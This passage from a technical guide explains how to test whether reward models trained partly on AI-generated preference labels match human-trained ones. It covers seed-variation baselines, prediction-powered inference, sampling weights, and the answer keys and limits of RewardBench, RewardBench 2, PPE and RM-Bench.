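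Labels collected this way measure the gap in accuracy between the two models but not the accuracy of either one. They also apply only to these two models, because a retrained version of either would disagree with the other on a somewhat different set of pairs. Even with the saving, the test uses 2,500 labels, more than the 2,000 human labels in the mixed-label model's training data.

### Comparing the gap with ordinary retraining variation

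A mixed-label model can pass a non-inferiority test and still choose differently from the full-human model on 20% of pairs, because the two models may be right on different pairs. To judge whether 20% is a lot, the developer needs to know how much two full-human models differ. Even models trained on identical labels will differ if they use different random seeds, since the seed sets things like the order of the training pairs and the starting values of the output layer.

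These differences can be substantial. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) uses four sets of prompts from a public benchmark to compare ten reward models trained under the same conditions. The score gap between the better and worse responses had an average variance across the models of 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. Scores run from 1 to 20, and on chat prompts the gap typically varied by about 1.5 points across training runs, which is enough to reverse the choice on a close pair.

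*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also reports meaningful disagreement among ten reward models trained on about 50,000 preference pairs, as many as in the running example. The only trainable part of each model was a final layer of about 2,000 parameters. Retraining every layer gives models more room to differ.

A stronger check therefore uses several training runs of each kind:

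1. Train the full-human model with, for example, five different seeds, and the mixed-label model with five seeds as well.
2. On a large pool of unlabelled pairs, measure the disagreement rate between every two full-human models.
3. Measure the disagreement rate between each mixed-label model and each full-human model, and compare the two averages.

If models trained only on human labels with different seeds disagree with each other on 12% of pairs, and the mixed-label models disagree with them on 13%, then replacing most of the human labels changed the model's choices little more than changing the seed did. If the mixed-label models disagree with them on 20% of pairs instead, the AI labels changed the model's choices well beyond what retraining with a new seed does.

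One mixed-label run isn't enough for this check. With five full-human runs and one mixed-label run, the mixed-label run would be the most unusual of the six one time in six even if the AI labels made no difference, so the result could never reach the 5% level. With five runs of each kind, the developer can see how extreme the actual grouping is among the 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five.

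This check needs no human test labels, and it can detect a change that leaves accuracy the same. It can't show whether the change is for the worse, because the mixed-label models might agree with people more often than the human-label models do on the extra pairs where the two differ. To find out, the developer can have people label those pairs.

Every reward model should start from the same base model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models and finds that those from different pretraining runs agreed substantially less on unfamiliar responses than those from the same run. Mixing base models would therefore raise the baseline level of disagreement and make almost any mixed-label model appear to match.

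A baseline that varies only the seed can also be too strict. Every full-human run learns from the same 50,000 labels, including their mistakes, and a second group of annotators would make different mistakes. Two models trained on labels from different groups would therefore probably differ more than two models trained on the same labels with different seeds. In the running example, the developer can't afford even one full-human model, but could run the check on the random sample of 5,000 AI-labelled pairs that people also labelled. Paying a second person to label those pairs would show how much the choice of annotator matters.

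Seed variation affects the accuracy test too. If a model's accuracy varies across retraining runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from seeds alone. More test pairs won't reduce this. A claim about the training method, rather than two particular models, needs an average over several runs.

### Adding AI-judged test pairs

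If people can label only 1,000 test pairs, the developer might have an AI judge label 100,000 more. Treating those as human labels would be a mistake, particularly if the judge also labelled the training data. The mixed-label model learned to imitate that judge, so the judge's labels will tend to favour it.

A larger AI-labelled sample doesn't fix this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes a test on 4,676 Chatbot Arena contests. With 100 contests, 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt wording contained the target value about 95% of the time. With 2,000 contests, they contained it only 78% of the time. The intervals narrowed as the sample grew, but the judge's errors still shifted their centre away from the target.

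Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to correct the AI ones. For each pair, let $Y = 1$ if the reward model picks the same response as the person and 0 otherwise. Let $f = 1$ if the reward model picks the same response as the AI judge and 0 otherwise. People and the judge both label $n$ pairs, and the judge alone labels another $N$ pairs, which are marked with a tilde below. The PPI estimate of accuracy against human labels is

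$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

The first sum is the accuracy according to the judge. The second is the average amount by which the judge is off, measured on the pairs that people also labelled. If the reward model's accuracy on the large set is 80% according to the judge, and the human-labelled pairs show that the judge overestimates it by 10 points, the estimate is 70%. The estimate is right on average even with a bad judge, as long as both sets of pairs are random samples from the same source.

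A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - f)}{n}.$$

When $N$ is very large, only the second term matters. With human labels alone, the variance would be $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. PPI therefore helps only if $Y - f$ has a smaller variance than $Y$.

Suppose that the judge and people agree on 68% of pairs, and that the reward model agrees with people on 70% and with the judge on 80%. These three figures determine how often each combination of agreement and disagreement among the three occurs.

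| | Reward model agrees with judge | Reward model disagrees with judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with person | 59% | 11% | 70% |
| Disagrees with person | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

$Y$ and $f$ differ on 32% of pairs, and the average difference is −0.1, so the variance of $Y - f$ is 0.32 − 0.01 = 0.31. The variance of the human labels alone is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With PPI, 1,000 human labels would therefore give only about as much precision as 680 human labels without it, so the developer would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

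A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this loss by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat a_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

Here $\bar Y$ and $\bar f_n$ are the averages of $Y$ and $f$ on the human-labelled pairs, and $\bar f_N$ is the average of $f$ on the pairs that only the judge labelled. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. The variance is smallest at

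$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

where it equals $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ multiplied by $1 - \rho^2/(1 + n/N)$. Here ρ is the correlation between $Y$ and $f$. In the example, the covariance is 0.59 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.03, the best weight is 0.19, and ρ² is 0.027. The variance falls from 0.21 to 0.204, a saving of less than 3%. The 100,000 AI labels are worth about 28 extra human ones.

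By published rules of thumb, the judge is also not worth using in this case. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends PPI when ρ² is at least 0.4 and treats a judge below 0.2 as too poor to use. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived a rule that accounts for prices. Under this rule, a cheap judge is worth paying for only if its mean squared error is below a certain fraction, always less than one, of the variance of the human labels. In the example, the judge's error of 0.32 is larger than the full variance of 0.21.

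Noise in the human labels limits how much a better judge would help. Suppose the judge always knew the true preference, but people still flipped 25% of labels at random. A reward model with 70% measured accuracy would then have 90% true accuracy. The correlation between $Y$ and $f$ would give a saving of only 11%, because the judge can account for the reward model's mistakes but can't predict which labels people flipped.

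PPI does somewhat better on the gap between two models, which a non-inferiority test measures. If the models differ on 20% of pairs and the judge agrees with people on 68% of those, the best weight on the judge's labels reduces the number of human labels needed by about 13%, from 3,100 test pairs to about 2,700. But the responses in those pairs are closer in quality than average, so the judge may agree with people less often on them, and at 60% agreement the reduction is only 4%. If the judge agrees with the mixed-label model on every such pair, its verdicts provide no information about which model people agree with.

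### Results on real human votes

Tests on real preference votes have mostly found savings this small. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, used public Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, to estimate how often GPT-4-1106-Preview beat other models. The full set of 5,360 human votes gave a win rate of 76%. For each setting, they made 1,000 random draws of 100 to 500 votes as the human labels and 1,000 or 2,000 other comparisons that only the judge labeled. The judge agreed with people on 72% of these comparisons, but the correlation between its votes and theirs was only 0.18, which implies a saving of at most about 3%. PPI++ was only marginally better than using the human votes alone.

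Their own method did considerably better. It trains a classifier to predict from the text where the judge will agree with people, and ignores the judge elsewhere. The classifier learns this from human votes, however, so a developer with only 1,000 labels might struggle to train one.

Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, also tested these methods on human votes. On Chatbot Arena, they used a small judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to help estimate Bradley-Terry scores for 20 models. With 500 human votes, the mean squared error of PPI++ was 99.6% of the error from human votes alone. With 2,000 votes, the best result was about 90%. On MT-Bench, with six systems and GPT-4 as the judge, the error of PPI++ was 91% of the error from human labels alone at 100 labels and 93% at 500. Untuned PPI was worse than human labels alone at every sample size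 they tried.

The main limitation is the judge's accuracy, not the statistical method. When Vadlamani and colleagues applied PPI++ to hourly bicycle rentals, using a predictor whose correlation with the true figures was 0.95, the error fell to 21% of what the labelled data alone gave. Language models can't yet predict an individual person's vote nearly that accurately, partly because one person's vote doesn't predict another's that accurately either.

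Other methods need fewer human labels but rely on stronger assumptions. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a judge wrongly passes or fails an answer, and use the human labels to limit those error rates to a plausible range. Their method had up to 9% lower error than comparable ones. A version that handled easy and hard cases separately had up to 30% lower error than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were few. If the limits are wrong, the estimates will be somewhat biased. This matters for a non-inferiority test because a bias of half a point would use up half of a one-point margin.

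Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, ranked a new language model without any human votes on it. They estimated how each AI judge's judgements differed from people's on older models, then used those differences to correct its judgements of the new one. On Chatbot Arena data, their estimates were more accurate than those of competing methods, and their intervals were narrower on average. They also proved that more AI judgements can't remove the uncertainty from the limited number of human votes on the older models. The method assumes that a judge differs from people in the same way on new responses as on old ones, which is doubtful if the new model was trained to score highly with that judge.

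### When the human-labelled pairs are not a random sample

To save money, a developer might have people label only the pairs on which the AI labeller was unsure. This is a sensible way to choose training labels, but these pairs make a misleading test set.

Suppose the AI labeller is unsure about one pair in five. On those pairs, the mixed-label model has a measured accuracy of 54% and the full-human model 59%. Both score 74% on the rest, so their accuracies over all pairs are 70% and 71%. A developer who tests only on the unsure pairs will find a five-point gap, although the gap over all pairs is one point.

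The test can also miss a real difference between the models. If the AI labeller confidently prefers long answers, people never label the pairs on which this preference is wrong, so the test can't detect that the mixed-label model has learned the preference.

PPI doesn't correct this automatically, because it assumes a random sample. The developer can correct it by giving every pair a known, nonzero chance of being sent to people, then weighting each label by one divided by that probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this weighting to keep their estimates unbiased. In the example, the developer might take 5,000 pairs and send people all 1,000 unsure ones and a random tenth of the 4,000 confident ones. The unweighted accuracy of the mixed-label model on these 1,400 pairs would be about 60%. Counting each labeled confident pair ten times gives 70%, the correct figure. The estimate is less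 precise than one from a random sample of the same size, since 400 labels represent 4,000 pairs.

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested PPI++ with and without the weights. They simulated a website that ranks ten language models and mostly collects votes on the current leaders, and built a 90% confidence interval for the difference between each pair of models. Without the weights, the interval for at least one pair never contained the true difference in 1,000 simulations. With the weights, the interval for the worst pair contained it 88% of the time, and the mean squared error was 36% lower than with weighted human votes alone.

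The 36% figure is probably too optimistic for real votes. The simulated voter was Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model that always votes for the response it scores higher, except in ties. Real voters are much less consistent, so an AI judge would predict their votes less well.

### Using the same human labels twice

Human labels also stop being a fair test once the developer has used them to make decisions. Developers often save many checkpoints (copies of a model from different points in its training) and keep the one that scores highest on the held-out pairs, so that score is partly due to luck.

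Suppose 20 checkpoints of the mixed-label model all have a true accuracy of 70%, and any two differ on 10% of pairs. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the best of the 20 will score about 71.3% on average. If the developer trained the full-human model only once and it scored 71%, the mixed-label model will seem more accurate. The developer can prevent this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of human labels and running the final test on another. Choosing among many labelling prompts or mixing ratios on the same 1,000 pairs inflates the score in the same way.

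The same problem affects the AI judge in PPI. If the developer adjusts the judge's instructions to fit the human-labelled pairs, the judge will look more accurate on those pairs than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo notes that systems for building AI judges rarely separate the data used to adjust the judge from the data used to check it.

Vadlamani and colleagues use cross-fitting, which avoids the bias without setting labels aside permanently. The developer divides the human-labelled pairs into, say, five parts, adjusts the judge on four, and measures its remaining error on the fifth. The developer repeats this with each part in turn, so every human label helps correct a judge that was adjusted without it. This works when the developer can readjust the judge automatically each time, but it doesn't remove the bias from instructions that the developer wrote after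 reading all the labels.

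## Accuracy on public benchmarks such as RewardBench

A public benchmark comes with prompts, responses and an answer key marking the best response to each prompt, so the developer doesn't have to pay for test labels. The developer scores every response with the reward model and counts how often the marked response scores highest. This accuracy measures agreement with whoever chose the best responses, so for a model trained on mixed labels, it matters whether people, a program or another language model wrote the key.

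### RewardBench and its mixed answer key

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. It is scored the same way as held-out accuracy, so random guessing gives 50%.

RewardBench's preference labels come from several sources. In most of the ordinary chat pairs, a much stronger model wrote the chosen response than the rejected one, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B. In others, an AI judge had already given the two responses very different ratings. The researchers then read the pairs and removed the bad ones, such as those in which both responses invented facts. In a harder chat section, most rejected responses look good but answer a slightly different question. In the safety section, the chosen responses refuse dangerous requests but answer harmless ones that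 only sound dangerous, such as how to describe an assassination in a novel. The reasoning section pairs correct code with a buggy copy, and reference solutions to maths problems with wrong ones.

"Prior Sets", the fifth section of RewardBench, is the only one that people labelled the way the developer's annotators would. It contains about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of each other section because it is noisy and lacks clearly defined tasks, so it makes up 11% of the overall score even though it is the most relevant to the developer's question.

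A reward model can score well overall on RewardBench and still do little better than guessing on the pairs that people labelled. Tulu 2 DPO 70B, a policy trained on AI ratings and used here as a reward model, scored 76.1 overall and 97.5 on chat, but 52.8 on those pairs. The AI labels are probably not the reason, because Starling-RM-34B, a conventional reward model that also learned from AI rankings, scored 71.4 on the same pairs, and Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models in general did badly on them.

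### RewardBench 2 and the problem of shared errors

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. Each of its 1,865 prompts has one right response and three wrong ones (except in the Ties domain), so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. At its release in 2025, leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The overall score is the unweighted average of six domain scores, and the researchers determined the right answer differently in each domain.

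| Domain | Prompts | What decided the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to agree; researchers made spot checks |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program tested the instruction; researchers checked every example |
| Math | 183 | A majority vote among model answers; researchers checked every example |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rubrics; researchers checked every example |
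| Focus | 495 | Construction: the wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Researchers wrote the questions by hand, with some AI help |

The Ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. For example, if it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and a wrong answer 1.0, the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so it gets full credit. If "green" had scored 1.2, the ranking would still be correct, but the model would be scoring red far above green for no reason.

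The factuality domain is the most worrying one for a mixed-label model because language models produced its answer key. GPT-4o first sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude then picked the most accurate of each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. This removes mistakes that only one of the models made but leaves those that both made, and a third language model is more likely to make those mistakes than others. If the developer's AI labeller makes them too, a reward model trained on its labels will repeat them, and they will be scored as correct.

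Malik and colleagues did not test this inference, but one of their results fits it. They trained reward models from five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two sets of preference data: 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and 80,000 pairs that the company Skywork selected from existing datasets. With every base model, the GPT-4o-labelled data gave a factuality score 8 to 13 points higher, while the Skywork data gave higher scores on safety and focus. Shared errors would produce a lead on factuality, but so would a larger dataset with more factual questions. There is also some evidence against the inference. Of the six domains, factuality had the highest correlation with the quality of answers that reward models picked in best-of-n sampling, which would be surprising if the domain mainly measured a preference for GPT-4o's mistakes.

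Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of factuality items, and the mixed-label model repeats the key's mistake on 60% of those while the full-human model does so on 20%. Errors in the key then give the mixed-label model a two-point advantage on factuality, enough to use up a two-point margin. The overall score averages six domains, so the advantage there is only a third of a point.

A developer can check this directly. If the two models differ on 15% of the factuality items, that is about 70 prompts, which a person with a search engine could verify in a few days. A quicker check is to compare the mixed-label model's lead on factuality with its lead on math and precise instruction following, where a program or a person decided the final labels. A lead that appears only on factuality should make the developer suspicious.

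### PPE keeps votes and correctness apart

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two sets of labels, neither of which relies on a language model's judgment. One set consists of 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages. Each vote compares responses from two of 20 strong models. Accuracy on this set excludes ties.

This benchmark is the closest of the three to held-out accuracy, and it has the same weakness, because each pair has only one person's vote. The best reward model in Frick and colleagues' results, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of AI judges matched 68.6%. Good models score within a few points of one another. The voters are visitors to Chatbot Arena, whose preferences may differ from those of the developer's annotators.

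For the other key, Frick and colleagues took 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model and marked each response right or wrong using the tests' own checking rules. Because all 32 responses come from one model, a reward model has to find the mistakes to do well and can't rely on recognising which model wrote the answer. They also discarded prompts on which nearly all or nearly none of the responses were right.

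This answer key has no annotator noise and doesn't reflect annotators' tastes. In their results, a baseline that judges responses only by length scored 46% on average and 31% on the coding pairs, so a reward model that learned from its AI labeller to prefer long answers would gain nothing from that preference here. It could gain accuracy on the votes if voters also prefer long answers.

Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a right answer to a wrong one, but they acknowledge that correctness and human preference don't necessarily align. Reward models can rank differently on the two measures. In results that Liu and colleagues collected for their Skywork-Reward-V2 models, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B scored 59.2 on human votes and 64.1 on correctness, while the older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 63.6 and 61.9. A developer can rely on the correctness score to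 claim that a mixed-label model spots wrong answers as well as a human-trained one. The score is weak evidence that the model has learned what people like, because human preferences weren't used to decide which answers were correct.

### Bad training labels can leave the score almost unchanged

Early evidence suggested that replacing human labels with worse ones hardly lowers a reward model's benchmark score, in which case equal scores would be weak evidence that two sets of labels are equally good. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) took four public preference datasets, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs, and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They concluded that accuracy on held-out pairs and on RewardBench barely changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong.

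Their own figures are a little less encouraging. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best held-out accuracy, typically about 93%. Those percentages understate the loss, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A model with 70% accuracy that keeps 93% of it drops to about 65%, which is a loss of about a quarter of its lead over guessing. On RewardBench, the chat and safety scores held up until about 40% of labels were wrong, but most of the models were too weak on hard chat and reasoning to show any effect.

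Accuracy tolerates random label flips because they shrink a reward model's margins without reversing them. The flips pull the model's probabilities towards 50% by the same formula that turns true accuracy into measured accuracy. At ε = 0.3, a probability of 88% becomes 65%, and the better response's lead falls from 2 points to 0.63. Accuracy stays the same because it only counts which response is ahead. Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in their models, whose probabilities bunched more tightly around 50% as the share of flipped labels rose. The Ties score in RewardBench 2 would also change little, since it compares two margins that shrink together.

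For closely matched pairs, flipping labels at a rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the information in each label by roughly $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 0.16 at a 30% flip rate. At that rate, 50,000 labels carry about as much information as 8,000 clean ones. The benchmark may not show much of this loss, because scores in Shen and colleagues' experiments often stopped rising with more data. On most RewardBench sections, 10,000 pairs did about as well as the full dataset, and 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. If 8,000 good labels are nearly enough for a benchmark, it can't distinguish well between 50,000 good labels and 50,000 mediocre ones. For the same reason, the small-human model in the running example may score close to the full-human model, so the developer should always benchmark that control too.

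More recent tests showed a clearer effect, at least on RewardBench. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of fewer than 9,000 human comparisons labeled on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random. Only about three in seven replacements reverse the preference, so the second column of the table gives a rough equivalent in flipped labels. The table also has a column for RM-Bench, a benchmark that reuses RewardBench's prompts and varies the style of the responses.

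| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Reversing about a third of the preferences lowered the RewardBench score by 12 points and the RM-Bench score by 6. Reversing a tenth lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points and left the RM-Bench score unchanged.

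Even the 3.9 points may not have come from the bad labels. In a second experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Models scored 80.8% on RewardBench with 75% of the labels changed this way and 84.6% with all of them changed. Scores on the reasoning section rose from 72.6% to 88.1%. More noise can't have improved the labels, so differences of this size probably come from chance variation between training runs. A developer who trains one mixed-label model and one full-human model could see a four-point gap on RewardBench, in either direction, that has nothing to do with who labelled the data.

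Malik and colleagues also trained three models on deliberately flipped labels, though they don't state what share they flipped. Two of these have unflipped counterparts with the same base model, dataset, learning rate and number of passes through the data. In one case, flipping lowered the score on RewardBench 2 from 55.5 to 41.4, on RewardBench from 76.2 to 67.9, and on PPE's correctness part from 59.2 to 54.5, but on PPE's human votes only from 62.5 to 62.2. In the other, scores fell sharply on every benchmark, including from about 60 to 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and from about 63.5 to 36.2 on the human votes. The score on human votes therefore fell clearly only in the severe case, while the other scores fell clearly in both. This isn't very surprising, because noisy votes shrink every gap between models.

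All of these experiments used random errors. If an AI labeller instead always prefers the more elaborately formatted answer, the margins on the affected pairs reverse rather than shrink. A benchmark will detect this only if it contains enough such pairs, which depends on the choice of benchmark and hardly on its size.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that the remaining differences mean little. Liu and colleagues plotted the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models against their average scores on newer benchmarks, of which the paper counts seven. The two rose together across the whole range. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the average on the newer benchmarks could be higher, lower or unchanged.

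In the main table of Liu and colleagues' paper, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 67.0 on the six newer benchmarks. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored 86.7 and averaged 67.7. Liu and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2 and averaged 68.6. Choosing among these three by RewardBench score would have selected the one with the lowest average on the newer benchmarks.

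One likely cause is that the models have little room left to improve. A model at 95% makes about 150 mistakes on 2,985 pairs, and some of those will be on pairs that are ambiguous or mislabelled. Another is that the leading models were not developed independently. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Developers copy what scores well, and in time the field adapts to one set of pairs. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either version. They suggested that the field had begun to optimise for the old one.

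Contamination occurs when a reward model's training data includes the test items or very similar ones. RewardBench is exposed to it because its prompts come from popular public tests. Its Prior Sets section has a milder form of the problem. Two of the models that did well there, UltraRM-13B and PairRM, had trained on other parts of the same datasets, so they were already fitted to those annotators' habits.

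A mixed-label model is at greater risk than a small-human one of having trained on benchmark items. Nobody reads 48,000 AI-labelled pairs one by one, and if the developer collected the prompts from public sources, some may be benchmark prompts. Suppose 5% of the benchmark's items are in the training pool, and the model gets all of these right instead of 75%. Its score rises by 1.25 points. The full-human model in the example trains on the same prompts, so it would gain too, but the small-human control would gain much less and would look worse than it is.

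Newer benchmarks make leakage harder. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues also checked all of the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests, which keeps the benchmark separate from the tests developers use on finished policies. The check doesn't cover a developer's private training prompts, so the developer has to search those for matches with the benchmark. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPE could also leak. Their remedy is to collect fresh votes, which Chatbot Arena can do at any time.

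### How closely benchmarks agree with one another

Published results conflict on whether benchmarks rank reward models similarly enough for a developer to use any of them. Liu and colleagues describe the correlations between benchmarks as weak. Malik and colleagues compared 17 of their own reward models and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two versions of RewardBench and 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

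The difference seems to come mostly from which models were included. Malik and colleagues' 17 models include the three trained on deliberately flipped labels, one of which scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far worse than guessing. Such models rank at the bottom of every benchmark, and a few extreme cases can produce a high correlation on their own. Without those three, the scores in their paper still give a high correlation of 0.90 between the two versions of RewardBench, but the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human votes drops to 0.46. The 14 remaining models range from 50 to 73 on RewardBench 2 but only from 59.5 to 63.5 on the votes.

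Benchmarks with answer keys based on correctness agree fairly well with each other, and all of them can identify a broken reward model. But they poorly predict which competent model matches more human votes, and the mixed-label and full-human models in the example are both likely to be competent.

### When a benchmark score is worth having

A low score is more informative than a high one. If the mixed-label model scores ten points below the full-human model on several benchmarks, something has gone wrong with the AI labels or the training, and the developer has found this out without paying for new labels. Equal scores rule out failures of that size but little else.

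Domain scores are often more useful than the average because they can expose a model that has learned a crude rule. On RewardBench's safety section, UltraRM-13B consistently favoured compliance. It scored the helpful answer higher on 95% of the harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, but it also scored the harmful reply above the refusal on about 80% of the dangerous or offensive ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat favoured refusal, scoring it higher on 93% of the dangerous requests but scoring the helpful answer higher on only 42% of the harmless ones. Their averages, 54 and 76, don't reveal these patterns. An AI labeller that is too cautious would leave a pattern like Qwen's in a mixed-label model.

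RM-Bench is useful for the elaborate-formatting problem because it reports results separately according to whether style favours the right answer. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 94.3 on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench it got 88.9% of pairs right when the better answer had the more attractive style and 42.1%, below chance, when the worse answer did. If the gap between those two conditions is much wider for the mixed-label model than for the full-human model, the AI labels have probably led the model to favour style, even if the two models' averages are equal.

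Scores for individual domains are less precise than the overall score. RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts for precise instruction following. If the two models differ in whether they get the answer right on 15% of prompts, the gap between them in that domain has a standard error of about three points. The overall score is a plain average across domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts, which raises the standard error of the overall gap to about 1.1 points. Under the non-inferiority test with a two-point margin, the developer could claim a match on the overall score only if the mixed-label model trailed by no more than about 0.2 points. These standard errors reflect only the choice of prompts, and variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty.

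Benchmarks are another reason to build all the reward models on the same base model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models are slightly biased towards text from the language model they were built on, and benchmark responses come from a limited pool of language models. A mixed-label model built on Llama could therefore beat one trained on human labels and built on Qwen partly because Llama wrote more of the preferred responses.

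## Comparing the policies that each reward model produces

Held-out pairs and benchmarks both test a reward model on responses that already exist. During policy training, the reward model scores responses from a policy that is changing to raise those scores, and the developer cares about how good the responses become. The direct test is to optimise a policy against each reward model and compare the two policies.

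### The procedure

1. Choose one starting policy, one set of training prompts, and a separate set of test prompts that neither the policies nor the reward models have trained on.
2. Make a copy of the starting policy for each reward model, and optimise each copy against its own reward model, with the same method and by the same amount.
3. Have every policy answer the test prompts with the same sampling settings.
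4. Show judges two answers to the same prompt, in random order and without the policies' names, and ask which is better.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one policy's answer to the other's, with a tie counting as half. The developer in the running example should compare five policies, one for each of the four reward models plus the untouched starting policy. Without the starting policy, the developer couldn't tell whether two policies tied because neither had improved. The developer still has no full-human reward model, so in practice they would use the two models trained on the 5,000 pairs that both people and the AI labelled.

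### How hard each method presses on the reward model

The hardest requirement to meet in this list is "by the same amount". The three common methods differ in how far they move a policy and how freely they search for responses that the reward model overrates.

Best-of-n is the easiest to quantify. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses from the new policy. Rank every response the starting policy might write by its score, and let $u$ be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. That density is also the ratio of new probability to old, so the divergence is

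$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At n = 16 this gives 1.84, so the selected response is typically about six times as likely under best-of-16 as under the starting policy.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. For example, if a policy gives each of two answers half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the policy rarely writes the same response twice, which is usually the case for long answers but not for one-word ones.

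Best-of-n beats the starting policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, as judged by the reward model that did the selecting. A fresh response from the starting policy can win only if it scores highest of all n+1 responses, which has a 1 in n+1 chance.

| n | Divergence (upper bound) | Highest possible win rate, by the reward model's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
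| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

People's win rates will be lower, because the reward model doesn't always pick the response they would.

DPO changes the policy's weights, but the reward model usually only labels pairs of responses that the starting policy wrote before training. It never scores the responses the policy produces later, so training can't reinforce new kinds of response that the reward model overrates. This can happen in PPO, because the reward model scores new responses from the updated policy at every step.

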